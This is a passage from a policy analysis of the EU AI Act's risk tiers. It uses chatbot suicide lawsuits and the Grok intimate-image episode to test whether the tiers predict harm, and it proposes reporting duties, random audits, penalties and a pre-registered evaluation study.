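Chatbot companies have already faced several lawsuits in the United States. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Mengesha and colleagues note that plaintiffs in such lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle several cases,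 including the one from Florida.

A settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death. The conversations are better evidence than most incident databases hold, because they record what the chatbot told the user and when, but they can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. The OpenAI case began after the Commission's incident data ended in May 2025, so the review could not count it.

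Lawsuits are also a poor measure of how common the harm is. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million by the end of that year, which would mean about 1.3 million people having such conversations each week. At that scale, even rare bad replies would reach many vulnerable users, but good replies could also help many. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the net effect. The lawsuits are therefore a strong reason to investigate lower-tier chatbots, but they do not show that chatbots are more dangerous per user than high-risk systems.

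### How AI-made intimate images became a banned practice

The Commission's incident data did show one clear gap in the bans. The original Article 5 did not mention AI tools that can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. Its bans on manipulation and exploitation did not apply because, as the Commission explains, these tools do not manipulate victims into harmful behaviour. A victim may not know that someone has altered her photograph.

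The issue became urgent because of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and the resulting images appeared publicly on the site. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature in January, and the Commission opened an investigation under EU platform law.

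| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's first bans apply, with none aimed specifically at sexual deepfakes |
| August 2025 | The Commission misses the deadline for its first review |
| Late December 2025 to January 2026 | Grok episode |
| 26 January 2026 | The Commission opens its investigation of X |
| 11 March 2026 | MLex reports a Commission letter saying that current bans do not cover sexual deepfakes |
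| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on the Digital Omnibus |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission publishes its review, which notes the gap |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU adopts the amendment |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

Bertuzzi reported in March that lawmakers and governments already wanted a ban, and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* dates the Omnibus deal to 13 days before the review came out, so the review cannot have started the push for one. But the incidents that revealed the gap were all in the OECD monitor by May 2025. If the Commission had met its August deadline, it could have warned legislators roughly four months before the Grok episode.

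The ban came less than a year after the Grok episode, which is fast compared with the 17 years the FDA took to reclassify surgical staplers. But an app called DeepNude had done much the same to photographs of women in 2019, more than seven years before the ban.

The amendment covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material. Providers break it in either of two situations:

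- They sell a system intended to make such material.
- Their system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, and they have not taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

The second situation is unusual for the AI Act because it does not depend on the purpose the provider describes. A general image generator can stay in the transparency tier if it has good filters, but is illegal without them. Its tier therefore depends partly on residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are applied, whereas most of the Act's tiers depend on the type of use.

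The European Union explains in the amending law that the new ban's rule on intimate images does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures in which intimate parts are not visible. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear. Producing such images of adults would not break the ban unless the images exposed more than that or depicted sexual activity.

A fair test of the tiers has to use the ones in force when each incident happened, because a ban can be added after the harm has occurred. In 2024, an app that undressed people in photographs was not specifically banned, but it would now be in the prohibited tier. If the MIT group relabels its database under the amended law, many old incidents could move into the prohibited tier, which would then seem to have predicted more harm than it did.

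### Do the tiers miss most harm?

Any estimate of how much harm the tiers miss depends first on which incidents are counted. Even if 26% of incidents involve high-risk systems, the tiers do not necessarily miss about three-quarters of the harm. In the Commission's count, incidents in Annex III areas were only a tenth of all incidents. But the Commission set aside half of the incidents, and about three-quarters of the rest related to Annex I, an Annex III area, or a practice that was banned or similar to a banned one. Some of those practices were legal, so three-quarters is an upper limit on the share that the tiers cover.

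The high-risk tier can also have a higher rate of incidents even though most incidents happen elsewhere. The table compares the MIT shares for the high-risk tier and the two lower tiers, using the Commission's original estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and a higher figure of 25%:

| Assumed share of systems that are high-risk | Relative risk of an incident, high-risk against lower tiers |
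|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 |
| 15% | 2.1 |
| 25% | 1.1 |

If 15% of systems are high-risk, for example, the relative risk is (26 ÷ 15) ÷ (69 ÷ 85), or about 2.1. On the Commission's assumptions, a high-risk system would be two to seven times as likely to appear in an incident as a lower-tier one. If a quarter of systems were high-risk, the tiers would hardly predict incidents. Nobody knows the true share worldwide, and the calculation counts every system equally, even a chatbot with a billion users.

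Data on how much people use each product would allow a better comparison, but they rarely exist. Self-driving cars are an exception. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported American crashes involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. They could not determine whether the rate of harm from deepfake scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks was rising or falling, partly because failed attempts usually go unreported.

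The strict duties for high-risk systems have not started to apply, so defenders of the tiers cannot yet credit those duties with keeping the high-risk tier's share of incidents low.

A better defence is that much of the recorded harm is crime. About half of the incidents in the MIT tracker were intentional. Criminal law already covers fraud and blackmail, so a product safety law is not necessarily at fault for leaving them out. Excluding intentional incidents would raise the high-risk tier's share from 26% to about 52% if every high-risk incident were unintentional, but would not change it if intentional incidents were equally common in every tier.

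However, criminal law and product rules can apply to the same harm. Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime in many countries, but legislators still regulated the tools, because one product with weak safeguards let millions of people make such images in seconds. Because the two kinds of law can overlap, the amending law requires member states to avoid punishing someone twice for the same conduct. The misuse of a product is a reason to consider its safeguards, particularly when the misuse is easy to foresee.

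Both counts also rely on news reports, which tend to miss less visible harms such as unfair refusals. In 2024 the *Guardian* did report that an algorithm used by Britain's welfare department had wrongly flagged more than 200,000 housing benefit claims for possible fraud or error over three years. But all those claims could be a single entry, as could Grok's three million images, so counting entries can greatly understate the harm in any tier.

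Unfair refusals are more likely to come from uses that Annex III lists, so the high-risk tier's true share of harm may be larger than its share in either count. Court records, surveys of applicants and audits of decisions could show how much larger, but neither the Commission nor the MIT group used these sources to sort incidents by tier.

The Commission sometimes treated a lack of incidents as evidence of low risk. It decided not to list AI for independent learning partly because it had found no incidents involving such systems. A lack of incidents is reasonable evidence if the likely harms are visible, such as a tutoring program insulting children, but it is much weaker evidence about a program that teaches some pupils slightly worse than others for years, because no single lesson would become a news story.

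## What the evidence implies for tiered AI rules

When products in the lower tiers harm people, regulators can move those products to a higher tier or add duties to the lower tiers. How easily they can move a product depends on the law that created the tiers.

### How a tier is changed in law

The FDA can move a whole type of device to another class by administrative order, without new legislation. It publishes a proposed order with the new information about the device's risks, convenes an expert panel, takes public comments and publishes a final order. The FDA proposed reclassifying surgical staplers in April 2019 and issued the final order in October 2021. A faster procedure would not have helped much, because most of the 17-year delay came before the proposal.

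The European Commission's power to amend Annex III is narrower. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use only if the systems are intended for one of the annex's eight areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the systems already listed. The areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

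The second condition is hard to apply because nobody has measured the risk of the listed systems. Article 7 also doesn't specify which of them to use for comparison. Matching the risk of the least dangerous listed use would be fairly easy, but matching the average could be much harder.

An addition takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either extends the deadline. The Commission may also have to wait until 2 December 2027 to add anything. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 7 applies from that date because the 2026 amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains it. But the amended Act also dates the Commission's power from August 2024, so it is not entirely clear when the Commission can start.

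Removing a use from the list is harder than adding one. The Commission must find that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. If a use has become safe because its controls work, it has to stay on the list, because removing those controls would reduce protection. The rule guards against treating a low injury count as proof that a product never needed its controls. It also means the list will probably grow over time.

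Under *Article 112*, the European Commission reviews the listed uses and the bans every year, but it need not review the eight areas until 2 August 2028, and then every four years. Because the duties for Annex III systems start in December 2027, the Commission will have at most eight months of official incident reports for its first review of the areas. The next is due in 2032, although legislators can act sooner, as they did when they banned AI tools for making intimate images without consent.

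### Which harms can move a product up

| Source of harm | Who could move it to a higher tier |
|---|---|
| Tenant screening, debt collection, car insurance pricing | The Commission, if it accepts that the use falls in a listed area and is as risky as the listed uses |
| Companion chatbots | Mostly legislators, because no area clearly covers them |
| Fake political videos made with a general video generator | Legislators, unless the provider intends the tool for influencing votes |
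| A practice harmful enough to ban | Legislators only |
| Software inside a medical device | Whoever changes the device law that Annex I refers to |

Article 7 lists eleven criteria for judging whether a new use is risky enough to be listed as high-risk, including exposure and past harm. Several of the others fit decisions that organisations make about people. The Commission must consider whether those affected can opt out, whether they have less power than the organisation using the system, and whether the outcome is easy to reverse. A family refused a flat by screening software would have a strong case on all three. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night can in principle stop, although the criteria also count vulnerability due to age. Companion chatbots might therefore score lower than software that rejects tenants, even if the eight areas covered them.

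The Commission must also consider whether other EU laws already prevent the harm or offer redress. This avoids duplicate rules, but it could leave out a harm that is still common even though it is illegal.

In its first review, the European Commission added tenant screening, debt collection and several kinds of insurance to the uses it will monitor. It also considered AI that helps authorities decide on firearms and driving licences, and found "scant evidence" for a high-risk label. But providers of unlisted systems don't have to report the harm those systems cause, so better evidence may accumulate slowly.

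### Basic duties for every tier

One remedy is to require every provider, whatever its tier, to offer a contact point for complaints, report any death or serious injury its product may have contributed to, and estimate its number of users each year. US device law already requires part of this. Makers of class I devices must file adverse event reports even when their products are exempt from review, which is why the FDA had thousands of reports about staplers. The FDA was slow to act on them, but without the requirement it would have received far fewer.

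AI law has no incident reporting requirement as broad. Article 73 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. As of May 2026, the only other AI incident reporting requirements they found were narrow laws in California and New York.

The burden would fall mostly on small firms and on the authorities that have to read the reports. A chatbot provider often can't know what happened to a user after a conversation ended, so under a general duty, careful companies could file many speculative reports while careless ones file none. A narrow duty would reduce this problem. For example, providers might have to report only deaths and hospital admissions they have been told about.

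Duties that apply to every tier are also hard to sustain politically. The AI Act originally required providers and professional users of AI in every tier to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. In 2026 the European Union weakened this to a duty to take measures that support staff knowledge, without guaranteeing any level of it, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. A reporting duty would face the same complaint, but it is easier to defend because regulators can't test whether the lower tiers are safe without reports.

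### Triggers based on the number of users

Extra duties could also begin when a product reaches a certain number of users or decisions. If a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer once in ten million conversations, a service with a million conversations a day will give one about every ten days, and a service with a billion will give about 100 a day. The chatbot's purpose and design are the same in both services, but the larger service can injure far more people, and its provider can spread the cost of safety work over many more users.

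EU law already uses exposure to decide who supervises a system. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, defined as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms and search engines must also assess their systemic risks under EU platform law. The amendments did not make audience size a criterion for the high-risk tier.

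To apply a user threshold, authorities would need a standard way to count users. A firm could split one product into several apps to stay below the limit, unless the law combined their user counts. The duties would also start only after many people had begun using the product.

A threshold based on the number of users would work badly as a replacement for the existing tiers, because popularity doesn't measure danger. A spelling checker with a billion users may never hurt anyone, while a program that sets radiation doses in 20 hospitals could kill patients. The threshold makes more sense as an addition to the tiers, with fairly light duties such as reporting incidents, publishing usage figures and paying for an outside test. The spelling checker's provider would lose little if the test found nothing worrying.

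### Tiers that follow a product's record

A regulator could also adjust a product's tier as evidence about it accumulates. The device data are a good reason to try this, since the recall history of a device's predicates helped predict its own recalls. An AI regulator could similarly look more closely at a new version of a system whose earlier versions had caused serious incidents.

For this to work, the regulator would need to know which products share a model or descend from one another. It would also have to allow for chance. Suppose 1,000 equally safe products each cause an average of two serious incidents a year, and the rule moves any product with five or more into a higher tier. In a typical year, about 53 products would reach five by chance alone. Many would have fewer incidents the next year, which would make the stricter tier look effective even if it did nothing.

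A bigger danger is that firms would stop reporting incidents. If each report brings a company closer to a costlier tier, it has a reason to interpret its reporting duty narrowly, and the most honest firms would end up with the worst records. Regulators could reduce this incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than incidents and using sources that firms don't control, such as hospitals and courts. They could also let a bad record trigger an investigation instead of an automatic change of tier, which would also address cases where the record reflects bad luck.

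### Random audits of low-risk claims

Complaints and news stories lead authorities to products that already look suspicious. To estimate how often firms wrongly claim a low tier, an authority has to audit systems at random. If it audited 300 randomly chosen systems and found 30 in the wrong tier, the true share would probably be between 7% and 14%. If it found none, the share would very likely be below 1%. Random audits would also raise the chance of detection for every firm, even those the authority had no reason to suspect.

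Auditors could draw a sample from the EU database, because providers must register systems for which they claim the Article 6(3) exemption. Auditors could use each entry to find the provider and request the full assessment. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control are in a non-public section, but authorities could sample those too.

The legal basis for random audits is less certain. Under Article 80, as the European Commission reproduces it, an authority evaluates a system's classification when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. A random draw doesn't provide such a reason. A separate paragraph allows "appropriate checks" that take the database into account, so an authority could probably start by checking the paperwork and open a formal evaluation if it found a problem. The Commission could settle this in its guidelines.

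Random audits would take staff time, and most would presumably find nothing wrong, so an authority with ten inspectors might catch more violators by following up complaints. It could do both, for instance by choosing a fifth of its cases at random. To find providers who never registered because they decided their use isn't listed, auditors would need a source other than the register, such as public procurement records, app stores or a survey asking employers what software they use.

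### Penalties scaled to the gain

A fine deters a profit-seeking firm only if:

Penalty > net gain from the lower tier ÷ chance of detection

In the earlier example, the software firm's net gain was €250,000, so with a 5% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed €5 million to deter it. If random audits raised the chance to 25%, the penalty would only have to exceed €1 million.

Existing law partly does this. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lists "financial benefits gained, or losses avoided" among the factors that authorities weigh when they set a fine. But the law also caps fines for breaches of the high-risk duties, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a compliance guide by the company BAUER GROUP. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, and the 2026 amendments extended this to small mid-caps, which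 are somewhat larger companies.

For small firms, this ceiling can be too low to deter. A firm with €20 million in turnover would face a fine of at most €600,000, so in the example the chance of detection would have to be above 42% for the fine to deter it. With a turnover below about €8.3 million, the largest possible fine would be less than the firm's gain, even if authorities caught every violator. The calculation leaves out two further deterrents, the cost of being forced to comply afterwards and the damage to the firm's reputation.

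The ceiling exists because a €5 million fine could bankrupt a small company that had misread a difficult rule, and experts often disagree about how to classify a system. Very high penalties would also push cautious firms to put safe products in the high-risk tier. A fairer scheme would make every firm that misclassified a system give up what it gained, and would add a fine of several times that gain only if the firm evaded the rules deliberately. Authorities would still have to estimate the gain and prove intent, which is another reason to prefer more audits over larger fines.

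### Laws that sort by something else

Other AI laws avoid some of these problems by sorting on different facts.

| Law | What puts a firm or system in the strictest group |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | The system makes, or is a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone, such as on a job, loan or home |
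| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The system is used in a listed area and may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights ("high-impact" AI) |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Revenue and computing power are much harder to disguise than a product's purpose, and few firms will be unsure whether the laws cover them.

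But these laws address a different kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that incident reports under these laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and come from only a handful of developers. Neither law covers a small company's biased hiring tool. Researchers also couldn't test such a tier by counting past incidents, because the catastrophes it is meant to prevent have not happened.

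Colorado's approach is closer to Annex III, but coverage depends on a system's role in a decision, so firms could dispute how much weight they give a score, as employers in New York City do. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and then considered replacing it, so the 2024 text is useful for understanding the law's design but not for determining what firms must do now.

South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, according to Levy and Perl, and the government promised at least a year without fines. The law's most useful feature here is that a company can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system counts as high-impact. That would help companies that are unsure how to classify borderline systems, but a company that wants to avoid the higher tier has little reason to ask. The reliability of the ministry's answer also depends on how well the company describes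 its product.

### The case for keeping tiers fixed

All the options above make a firm's duties less predictable. A hospital buying a system on a ten-year contract needs to know which rules will apply to the system, as does a start-up raising money to develop one. If a popular product could move up a tier at any time, investors might avoid whole categories of useful software. Regulators can reduce this uncertainty by giving long notice, but more people are exposed to the old version in the meantime.

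Fixed tiers also make sense where harm is rare and irreversible. If a system runs for a total of n years without a disaster, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that an AI controller for a chemical plant causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 years would therefore take about 30,000 plant-years without one. A regulator that waited for such a record could not in practice act before the first disaster.

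For new technology, which has no track record, Levy and Perl propose testing as a substitute. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions the system must handle. Software would then make many small random changes to a test input, score how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time, and use the scores to estimate how often it would fail. In one study of small networks with about 300 neurons, the estimates were within 1% of the exact figures and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

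This could give regulators a numerical estimate of risk before anyone has been hurt. However, the estimate assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, at least after a mathematical adjustment, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always do so. Errors in that assumption matter most for very rare failures, which are the ones regulators of dangerous systems care about. The method also measures random errors, not deliberate attacks, and it can't show whether the answers treated as correct for a hiring tool are fair. For now, it is more promising for a braking system than for most uses in Annex III.

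The three arguments support assigning a tier before sale and keeping it stable for a while. They give much weaker support for leaving a tier unchanged after years of evidence, particularly where the harm is common enough to measure.

### Critics of the 2026 amendments

The amendments satisfied neither side of the debate about how strict the Act should be. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act still over-regulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems. Raposo describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave the EU more time.

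Other critics think the EU went too far in relaxing the rules. More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider Digital Omnibus package when the Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the EU's data protection authorities objected to dropping the registration requirement for exempt systems. Some of the criticism predates the amendments. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar cited by Levy and Perl, attributes the broad exemptions in Article 6(3) to industry lobbying. Legislators left those exemptions in place.

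Raposo's description fits the postponed dates better than it fits some of the other changes. Under the amendments, the high-risk duties also no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028, and workers will have equivalent protection only if it does this well and on time. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can now lift individual AI Act duties where the law covering the product is at least as protective. This could reduce duplication, but it could also weaken protection if the Commission accepts weaker rules as equivalent.

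No provider has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so neither side has evidence of their effects. The device evidence gives each side limited support. Rogers found little sign of harm after the FDA relaxed rules for well-understood device types, but also some evidence that premarket review is more useful for newer ones. Most AI systems in Annex III are new, which favours keeping the duties for them until there is a record to judge by.

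### A test that regulators could run

The start of the high-risk duties in December 2027 is a good opportunity to collect that record properly. Regulators should pre-register the study by publishing its plan before they see any results. Researchers reached opposite conclusions from similar medical device recall data depending on whether they counted supplements as devices, and the same could easily happen with AI if analysts choose their definitions after they see the results.

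The plan could work as follows:

1. Draw random samples of high-risk systems, systems that claim the Article 6(3) exemption, and systems outside Annex III. The EU database can supply the first two groups, but the third needs another source, such as a survey of businesses.
2. Have two assessors independently assign each system a tier under the law in force that day, without seeing any incident reports. Publish how often they agree, and keep the labels fixed.
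3. Look for harm equally hard in every tier for two years, using surveys of affected people, complaints, court records and hospital data. Analyse Article 73 reports separately, because they cover only the high-risk tier.
4. Ask a panel to rate the severity of each case without knowing the system's tier.
5. Collect exposure from providers, counted in users or decisions.
6. Report the harm rate per use, the relative risk, the sensitivity and the AUC, and say in advance which results would count as failure.

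Mengesha and colleagues offer a useful template for what to count, which is the number of harmful events in a given period among a given group with a given exposure. For hiring software, the study might count how many EU job applicants whose applications are scored by a program are wrongly rejected each year because of an error or unlawful bias. For chatbots, it might count how many conversations about suicide include the chatbot encouraging it. The two rates can't be compared directly, so the study would have to use the panel's severity ratings to put them on a common scale.

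Collecting data on exposure may be easier than it sounds. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The template could include a field for the number of users or decisions, but it will be voluntary and won't cover the lower tiers, whose providers would have to be asked separately.

The sample size the study needs depends on how common harm is. The table shows roughly how many systems each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

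| Systems causing serious harm within two years, high-risk tier | Lower tiers | Systems needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 280 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 9,400 |

A study of 900 systems per group would be expensive but feasible for the EU as a whole. A study of 9,400 per group probably would not be feasible, so the test could assess whether tiers predict fairly common harms, such as wrongful refusals, but not rare disasters.

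The high-risk duties will also complicate the comparison, because they should reduce harm in the top tier. Regulators could partly correct for this by starting the survey in 2027, before the duties apply. They could also compare newer systems with older ones, which are exempt if they were on the market before the duties began and have not changed. Providers can keep selling new copies of these exempt systems, so systems with the same use will be on the market under different controls. A lower rate of harm among the newer ones would suggest that the duties work.

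This comparison would be less reliable than an experiment, because newer systems may be safer anyway and some firms will rush weak products out before the deadline. The researchers could check for a rush by counting launches in the months before and after the deadline. They could also compare the same two periods for systems that the duties never cover, to see whether newer systems are safer even without the duties.

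The plan should also commit regulators to acting on the results. If an unlisted use in one of the eight areas caused at least as much serious harm per use as comparable listed ones, the Commission would have the evidence to add it under Article 7. If the harm came from outside those areas, regulators would refer the finding to legislators. A listed use would be a candidate for removal only if harm was also low among the older systems that never had to meet the duties.
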